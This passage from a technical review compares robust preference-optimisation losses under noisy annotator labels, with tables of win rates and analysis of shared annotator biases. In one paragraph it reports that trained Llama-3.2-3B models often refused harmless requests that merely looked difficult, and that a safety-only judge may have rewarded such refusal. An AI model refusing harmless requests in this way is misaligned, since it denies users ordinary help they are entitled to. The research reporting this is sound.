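- The chosen output is the preferred one and the annotator was right, with probability 0.119 × 0.8 = 0.095.
- The rejected output is the preferred one and the annotator was wrong, with probability 0.881 × 0.2 = 0.176.

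The probability that the label is correct is therefore w = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.176) = 0.35. This completes the expectation step. The maximisation step trains the model on a mixture of the DPO loss for the label and the DPO loss for its reverse,

w L(z) + (1 − w) L(−z).

The first part pushes towards the label with a strength of 0.35 × 0.881 = 0.309, and the second pushes back with 0.65 × 0.119 = 0.077. The net push is 0.23, compared with 0.88 under DPO, 0.68 under cDPO and 1.21 under rDPO with ε at 0.2.

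The same step updates the annotator's reliability, η, to the average w of their labels, though in practice the method moves η only part of the way. If this annotator's only other label in the batch has a margin of 2, its w is 0.97 and the average is 0.66. With an update rate of 0.1, η would go from 0.8 to 0.786.

According to *RE-PO*, a low w reverses the update, towards the output that the annotator rejected. But the formula gives no such reversal when w is computed from the current margin, as it is in the published algorithm. The net push simplifies to w − σ(z), which is positive whenever η is above one half, so the update still favours the output that the annotator chose. A suspicious label loses most of its influence, but any movement towards the opposite order has to come from other pairs.

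When η is fixed and the same for every annotator, RE-PO's gradient equals that of the noisy-label likelihood, which cDPO replaces with an upper bound. A single function of the margin can therefore produce it. RE-PO's advantage comes from giving each annotator a separate reliability. At a margin of −2, the gradient has a strength of 0.60 for a label from an annotator who is right 95% of the time, but only 0.05 for a label from one who is right 60% of the time.

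The reliability estimates depend on the accuracy of the model that produces them. At the start of training every margin is zero, so w equals η for every label and the averages provide no information about the annotators. *RE-PO* proves that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but that match is the goal of training.

PLC-DPO allows for a third possibility, that the two outputs are about equally good. It subtracts the running average of recent margins from a pair's margin, then divides by the standard deviation of those recent margins. A high result counts as evidence that the label is correct, a very low result that it is flipped, and a result near zero that the pair is a tie. The method then mixes three losses in proportion to this evidence: DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards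 zero. Training begins with plain DPO because early margins are uninformative.

RW-DPO gives each pair its own reliability. A penalty keeps this at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount, so most pairs train as they would under DPO. With the settings used for the language model, reliability cannot fall below 0.54. A label with a reliability of 0.5 would have no influence, so RW-DPO nearly ignores the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. The loss that Alfano and colleagues found by search with 30% of labels flipped treats these labels in much the same way.

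After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO mixes the reversed loss into the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins. It also reduces the influence of the pairs in the batch with the highest losses, whatever the cause. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, reducing the influence of high-loss pairs improved results more than mixing in the reversed loss. When they put the flipped pairs in the early phase, before any mixing begins, CompassDPO did worse than with flips spread throughout training but still beat DPO.

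Since the experimenters know which labels they flipped, they can check how well a method finds them. Luo and colleagues found that RW-DPO assigned lower reliability to about 30% of the flipped pairs and to 11 to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 30%, half of the pairs it marked down were correctly labeled. At 10%, three quarters were.

PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its correction to flipped pairs. At each flip rate, flipped pairs received the same share of the total correction as their share of the data. One reason may be that PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin from each pair's margin. If the average is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is treated as slightly suspicious even though the model's ranking matches the label. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it treats a pair as suspicious only when the model's ranking contradicts the label.

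Yet the two methods have practically the same win rates, 54.0 and 54.1 on average. Finding the flipped pairs therefore can't be what produces most of the gain, unless PLC-DPO found them earlier in training. (Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the finished model.)

After a single pass, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO by about 11 points on labels without added flips, but by only 5 or 6 at a flip rate of 30%. After the second pass, their lead instead grew with the noise, from about 3 points without added flips to about 20 at a flip rate of 30%. Some of the first-pass lead may come from errors already present in UltraFeedback, but much of it is probably a general benefit of the methods on this benchmark, like the gain from the searched losses on clean data for the robot.

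### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

In real use nobody knows ε, so how a method performs with a wrong value matters as much as how it performs with the right one. There is little direct evidence on this from language models. Luo and colleagues supplied the true rate, and Liu and colleagues say only that they followed the settings recommended in the original papers. Chowdhury and colleagues varied ε on the dialogue data, but they didn't know the true rate.

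The clearest figures come from the linear simulation by Luo and colleagues, who used clean validation data to choose each method's settings from a short list. The figures are relative errors, so lower is better.

| Random flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.178 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.285 |
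| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.398 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.612 |

rDPO was twice as accurate with a tenth of the labels wrong as with none wrong. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor result on clean labels to the assumption of a positive flip rate. rDPO corrected for shrinkage that had never happened and so exaggerated every preference. RW-DPO lost little on clean labels because it leaves a pair alone until the model contradicts it. (The validation labels were clean, which helps every method here and which a developer with noisy data would not have.)

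The language models trained by Liu and colleagues showed nothing of this cost. With no flips added, the win rates were:

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.23 | 45.27 | 46.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.70 | 72.91 | 81.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.19 | 59.48 | 82.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.81 | 67.65 | 82.74 |

On the three stronger models, rDPO gained 7 to 13 points over DPO. If ε was above zero, as it must have been for rDPO to differ from DPO, then assuming flips clearly helped even though nobody had added any. The original labels may contain enough errors to justify the correction. Another possible explanation is that rDPO made the models refuse more often, since the judge looked only at safety and a model that refuses every request would score very well. rDPO keeps widening the margins however large they get, which would move a model further towards refusal, and one pass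 at a low learning rate leaves little time for the margins to become extreme. Liu and colleagues did find that all their trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B often refused harmless requests that merely looked difficult.

Even the true flip rate can be the wrong ε for cDPO, because the flips have already smoothed the labels. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, the final margin is 0.81 with ε at 0.1 and 0.39 with ε at 0.3. Both are below plain DPO's margin, which is itself too low, so the best ε is zero unless memorisation is a danger. Luo and colleagues gave cDPO the true rate, so its disadvantage grew with the noise.

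A proper test would train the same language model at several true flip rates and, at each one, try several assumed rates, including zero. It should also report results separately for assumed rates above and below the true rate, since in theory overestimating the rate harms rDPO more than underestimating it.

### Testing rDPO on the noise it assumes

Uniform flips at a known rate are exactly the noise rDPO assumes, so they should suit it as well as any label noise could. It still trailed PLC-DPO by 4 points at 10% flips and by 14 at 30%. Evidently, an unbiased loss does not guarantee the best result on a finite dataset, even when its assumptions about the noise hold.

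rDPO's own decline is about what the theory would lead us to expect. By the rule from its error bound, the 19,852 pairs are worth about 12,700 clean pairs at 10% flips, 7,100 at 20% and 3,200 at 30%. With less information, the model should get worse.

The win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed level as more labels were flipped, even though no method can restore information that the flips have destroyed. One possibility is that the win rate on this benchmark doesn't require much of that information. Perhaps a few thousand labels are enough to learn what the judge generally rewards, such as fuller or better organised answers, and the score then depends mostly on how far a method moves the model towards such answers. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since both methods lost more accuracy on clean pairs than plain DPO did. Between flip rates of 0 and 30%, accuracy fell from 65.1 to 61.2%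 for RW-DPO and from 64.0 to 61.0% for PLC-DPO, but only from 66.7 to 65.3% for DPO.

The benchmark also uses a single reward model as its judge. If that judge is biased, for instance towards long answers, it would favour whichever method moves the model furthest in that direction. Repeating the comparison with a second judge and answers of equal length would show how much of the 20-point lead when 30% of labels are flipped is real.

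Another weakness is that each group of researchers chose the competitors for its own method. Cho and colleagues report that, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate against DPO of 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, RE-PO won only 43.8% of comparisons with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, although the *RE-PO* paper reports clear gains over DPO. Dr. DPO was about level with DPO on the same prompts for all three models, but 13 points ahead in Liu and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-2.8B. Either the methods are very sensitive to the model and the task, or the researchers did not take equal care with all the baselines.

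Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a competitor's benchmark and released settings. Their method still had a small advantage, because they chose its cut-off on one of the runs with 20% of labels flipped, while PLC-DPO kept its preset. This can't have mattered much, since the three cut-offs they tried gave almost the same win rate on that run.

None of the three 2026 comparisons that tabulate cDPO and rDPO scores includes a loss found by automated search. DiscoPOP, one such loss, is a drop-in replacement for the DPO loss, so adding it to the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used would take one training run per flip rate and seed.

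## Errors made by real annotators

Experimenters who flip labels choose the pattern of errors, and most flip every label with the same probability. Real annotators' errors follow different patterns, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers can still learn something about these errors by having several people label the same pairs or one person label the same item twice.

### What agreement rates can show

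*TaP* (2025), which describes a framework for generating preference data, measured agreement on 300 randomly selected pairs. Two people gave the same label on nearly 80% of them, compared with 60 to 75% in the figures the paper cites. Language models agreed with each other on more than 90%.

An agreement rate gives a flip rate only under an assumption about the errors. If every label is wrong independently with probability ε, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate A is then (1 − ε)² + ε², and solving for the flip rate gives

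1 − 2ε = √(2A − 1).

An agreement of 80% implies a flip rate of 11%, and agreements of 75% and 60% imply 15% and 28%. Quite different patterns of error can also produce an agreement of about 80%:

| Pattern of errors | Agreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every label is wrong with probability 11.3% | 80% | 11% |
| Annotators guess on two pairs in five and are always right on the rest | 80% | 20% |
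| Annotators favour short answers, as in the earlier example | 82% | 20% |
| Every annotator always picks the shorter answer, which is worse in a quarter of pairs | 100% | 25% |

The last row shows why high agreement between language models is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Models that have learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether annotators agree with themselves. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases, or 20%. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The two exchanges were identical in 44 of the inconsistent cases, and the researchers judged that the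 annotator probably had no real preference in 25 of those 44.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same test gave a rate of 36%. This figure probably overestimates error, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the repeated ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

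These are scores for single items, so they don't directly give a flip rate for comparisons, but they suggest that flips would be most common when two answers are close in quality. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the shift between an annotator's two scores has a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution and an annotator compares two answers by scoring each one separately, the annotator will pick the worse answer 37% of the time when the true scores differ by 5 points, 16% of the time when they differ by 15, and 2% of the time when they differ by 30. Annotators who see both answers side by side may be more consistent, but their errors would still concentrate on close pairs.

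In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and harm ratings may come partly from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, errors that made annotators more lenient would not average out like random label flips. Screening annotators by demographic, ideological or psychological traits wouldn't help much, because those traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

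Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) identifies ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values as sources of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about safety because they worked from different professional frameworks. A loss that corrects for flips treats the minority view here as noise. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, rDPO with ε set to 0.4 turns the 20-point lead for short answers into a 100-point lead, as if everyone wanted them.

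### A bias that annotators share

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common sources of error in preference data include annotators preferring longer answers because they look more helpful, and preferring confident wrong answers because they are fluent. No loss based only on the margin can solve the problem caused by biases like these.

Suppose that 65% of the labels in a dataset favour the longer of two answers. Careful readers might prefer the longer answers at that rate, or they might prefer the shorter ones while the annotators skimmed and took length as a sign of effort. Both situations can produce exactly the same dataset. A loss that receives only the margin and the label then produces the same model in both, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them. This holds for DPO, rDPO, every symmetric loss and any other loss of this kind that a search could find.

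Collecting more labels per pair and taking the majority makes a shared bias stronger. If three annotators each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each annotator wrong 65% of the time on certain pairs, the majority is wrong on 72% of them. *RE-PO* estimates how reliable each annotator is, but once the model has learned the shared bias, the few annotators who resist it will look unreliable. Swapping the positions of the two answers, as Nishimori and colleagues do to handle asymmetric noise, does not correct a length bias either, because each answer keeps its length.

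The missing information has to come from outside the labels. Developers could have experts relabel a sample, or decide that length should not count and give the loss access to length. The remedies listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which include separate labels for style and fact-checking, also lie outside the loss. A search over objectives with access to the true reward could find a margin-based loss that happens to work well for one bias, but the same loss would give wrong results on a dataset where the annotators' apparent bias was a real preference.

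### Robust losses on the datasets' own errors

One way to test losses on real errors is to train on human labels without adding any flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) did this as part of a test of a new method, UDPO. Its loss is

−log [(e^z + a) / (e^z + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, UDPO's loss is the ordinary likelihood loss for noisy labels, which cDPO replaces with an upper bound. Without that replacement, the gradient shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label.

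The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge. People labelled the Helpful and Harmless (HH) and TL;DR pairs, and a language model labelled the UltraFeedback pairs.

| Data and model, no added flips | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | 75.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
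| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 72.2 | 69.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| TL;DR, Qwen-3-1.7B | 73.9 | 67.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen-3-8B | 56.3 | 55.1 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 60.6 |

rDPO beats DPO in every row and cDPO never does, so the usual order under uniform flips also appears on the datasets' own errors. It would be easy to conclude that rDPO is correcting those errors, but the results for IPO count against this. IPO makes no correction for a flip rate, yet on TL;DR it gains about as much over DPO as rDPO does. DPO may simply have been a weak baseline there.

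The tuning also looks incomplete. The paper reports a search for the best hyperparameters of every baseline, yet cDPO is almost 7 points behind DPO on TL;DR with Qwen. Since cDPO is the same as DPO when ε is zero, a search that included very small values of ε should have produced a smaller gap.

A second experiment helps explain rDPO's advantage. The researchers applied the same corrections to a separate reward model, generated 20 answers to each prompt with the starting model, and used the reward model to select the best one. The rDPO correction beat the plain reward model in only two of the six settings without added flips. This selection depends only on the order of the rewards, but rDPO corrects only their strength. Its gains in the table therefore probably come from moving the language model further from its starting point. The UDPO loss beat the plain reward model in all six settings,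 so it seems to have improved the order as well.

The paper also proves that UDPO still reaches the right optimum when the assumed flip rate is too high. If errors are more common on some pairs than on others, a single assumed rate is enough as long as it is at least as high as the rate on the worst pair. This would be useful with real annotators, but it can hold only if careful annotators would be unanimous on every pair. Suppose they split 90 to 10 on a pair, no labels are flipped, and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. At that rate, at most 80% of the labels could agree, so the loss treats the 90% majority as unanimous and pushes the margin up without limit. The guarantee therefore fails on close pairs, where careful annotators disagree and real errors are probably most common.

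### ROPO: a robust loss with filtering

*ROPO* changes both the loss and the data. In the paper's main setting, the loss is about 0.25 times the DPO loss plus 3.5 times the symmetric sigmoid loss. The gradient weight is 1.00 at a margin of zero, 0.58 at −2 and 0.31 at −4. Labels that conflict with the model's ranking therefore have less influence, but the DPO term keeps their influence above zero.

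ROPO alternates training with filtering. After each round, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. It then samples new answers from the model to the prompts in those pairs, pairs them with the original answers, and always treats the original as the better one. For each prompt, it adds the new pair with the lowest loss. This keeps the prompt in use, but if both original answers are poor, ROPO still trains the model to prefer one of them to the model's own answer.

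In the 2024 version, the researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with uniform flips, and GPT-4 judged the answers. These are the average win rates over the six combinations:

| Added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 74.9 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 55.9 | 60.5 | 74.1 |
| 40% | 55.3 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

rDPO is again ahead of cDPO, in 10 of the 12 cases with flips. Without added flips, however, rDPO averages about 2 points less than DPO, which disagrees with the UDPO experiments. ROPO's lead over DPO is already almost 10 points at that stage. The paper takes ROPO's lead as a sign that the datasets contain many errors of their own.

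An experiment with Mistral on UltraFeedback tested ROPO's robust loss with and without its changes to the data. With no added label flips, the loss alone had a win rate of 89.2%, compared with 90.6% for DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, it had 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. The loss helped with injected errors but not with the errors already in the data. Adding filtering and new answers raised the win rate on the unflipped data to 91.1%, so ROPO's small lead over DPO there came from changing the data.

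The version of *ROPO* published at ICML in 2025 goes beyond uniform flips. According to its abstract, ROPO also outperforms all baselines under four practical noise settings, and its advantage grows with the noise rate. This result does not show whether cDPO and rDPO keep the same order relative to each other. A separate experiment found that their order changed when flips depended on the content.

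### FA-DPO: flips that depend on the content

Xu and colleagues designed their method, FA-DPO, for errors that are more common on some pairs than on others. It uses the same likelihood loss as UDPO but gives each pair its own flip probability, which a small logistic model estimates from features such as the length of the answers. These are the resulting gradient weights:

| Estimated flip probability | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
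|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

When the estimate is above one half, the weight becomes negative and the model learns the opposite of the label. This lets FA-DPO correct a group of pairs in which most labels are wrong, which a loss that depends only on the margin can't do.

The labels alone still can't show which group is wrong. If FA-DPO reverses the model's preference on a pair and replaces the flip probability ε with 1 − ε, the probability of the observed label stays the same. The method has to start from a model that is mostly right, so it begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO. In one set of tests with 20% flips, the model ranked 97 to 99% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it. If a bias affects most of the dataset, the model will learn the bias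 during the warm-up.

Xu and colleagues built a random logistic model of the annotator's errors and flipped every pair with a modeled error probability above 0.8. They adjusted this model to reach the intended overall flip rate. The table gives win rates against the language model before preference training, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of the HH data with a much larger gap between chosen and rejected answers.

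| Model, data and flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 10% | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.7 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| 30% | 64.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, 10% | 34.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 30.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 | 54.3 | 82.9 |
| 30% | 21.1 | 37.8 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 87.7 |
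| 40% | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 62.9 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| 40% | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 45.8 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 61.4 |
| 40% | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 59.0 |

cDPO beats rDPO in 8 of the 12 rows, reversing their order under uniform flips, and on UltraFeedback rDPO is below plain DPO in 7 of 8. The mathematics predicts this kind of reversal, because when most labels in a group of pairs are wrong, rDPO amplifies the wrong preference and cDPO weakens it. On Pythia-1B with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, rDPO ranked only 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 53.9% for cDPO. On HH_Golden, however, rDPO won more often at three of the four flip rates. The paper's table of hyperparameters doesn't list the flip rates assumed for cDPO and rDPO,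 so tuning may account for some of the differences.

ROPO was also less stable on these flips. When the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, its win rate with Mistral on UltraFeedback fell by 18 points. In the ROPO paper, with uniform flips and a different opponent, it fell by only 1 point.

The win rates need careful interpretation. With 40% of the preference labels in UltraFeedback flipped, Pythia-1B trained with DPO distinguished good answers from bad ones with only 51.9% accuracy, but still won 64% of comparisons with the starting model. Something other than the preference labels must have improved its answers or led the judge to favor them.

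FA-DPO wins in all 12 rows, but the test suited it unusually well. The simulated errors and the method's estimates both come from logistic models that use the same family of features. Those features also fully determine which labels are flipped, whereas a real annotator who struggles with long answers still gets many of them right. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, the researchers also removed pairs with similar quality scores, which people probably get wrong most often. FA-DPO's advantage in generating answers appeared only with the simulated errors. On the full UltraFeedback data without added flips, its win rate was 66.9%, about the same as DPO's 67.0%.

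### When the chosen answer is poor

Correct labels can also mislead a model if the answers they favour are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Raising the quality of both while keeping the gap between them constant also helped, which the Bradley-Terry model does not predict.

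The paper explains the pattern with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, that model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β),

where π_w(y) is the answer's share of the chosen answers and π_l(y) its share of the rejected ones.

In one example, answers are good, fair, poor or terrible, the reference model produces each type equally often, and β is 1. The chosen answers are 60% good, 30% fair, 5% poor and 5% terrible, and the rejected ones are 10% good, 30% fair, 50% poor and 10% terrible. The trained model then gives good answers 79% of the time. Swapping the shares of poor and terrible answers among the rejected ones doesn't change this figure, but replacing half of the good chosen answers with fair ones lowers it to 54%. The quality of the rejected answers still matters when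 they become similar to the chosen ones, because the ratio of each type's share among chosen answers to its share among rejected ones then approaches 1, and the model learns little.

The paper also proves that DPO does not raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. The proof treats each answer separately. A real language model can generalise from similar answers, so the limit is less strict in practice, but a dataset without good answers still does little to teach the model to produce them. The paper therefore recommends including enough high-quality answers in the data. It also considers a simplified setting in which the chosen answers are fixed and good while the model generates the rejected ones during training. In that setting, DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

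So for robust losses, handling flips better can't replace better answers. In the robot experiments by Alfano and colleagues, some losses found by search performed well on mixed-quality data, but every such dataset contained many trajectories from the good agent.

### Learned losses in image classification

Researchers in image classification have been testing learned losses on real errors for longer. In *Searching for Robustness*, Gao, Gouk and Hospedales searched for a loss using artificial label noise, then applied it to new tasks. They reported that it compared well with earlier robust losses on both synthetic and real label errors, so a loss found on artificial noise can also be useful on real errors.

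Wei and colleagues (2022) had three people label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, deer and lorries. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. At least one of the three labels was wrong on about 40% of images, and the majority label was wrong on about 9%. If the errors had occurred independently at the same rate and been spread evenly over the other nine classes, these figures would have been about 44% and 6%. People therefore mislabelled the same images more often than chance would predict. Wei and colleagues concluded that human errors depend on the individual image, so even a separate error rate for each class doesn't describe them well.

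A search at a single flip rate can find a loss that works only at that rate, as Alfano and colleagues' search did at 10% flips. If they had scored each loss on the sum of its results at 10% and 30% flips, the loss found at 30% would have beaten the one found at 10% by 7,251 points to 5,495. Almost all of that difference comes from the data with 30% flips, because the losses differ little when there is less noise. Searching over a range of rates therefore favours losses that work at the highest rate.

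A range of uniform error rates still covers only one pattern of errors. In every such dataset, the correct label is the more likely one on every pair, so a loss that favors the majority label always does well. To prepare a loss for human errors, a search would also need to include errors that depend on length, difficulty or style, and hold out some of these patterns for a fair test.

Success on images is weaker evidence of success on preference pairs than it may seem, partly because a pair has only two possible labels. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, spread evenly, the correct class gets 60% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 4%, so the correct class is still about 13 times as common as any other. At the same error rate on preference pairs, the correct label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

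An image of a deer has a correct label that experts can check, whereas two careful people can disagree about which answer is more helpful. A classifier only has to choose among the given classes, so ranking the labels better is enough, but a language model has to write new answers. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the models trained with the losses that ranked pairs best did not write the best answers, so a loss that passes a test on human image labels would still need to be tested on the text that the trained model produces.
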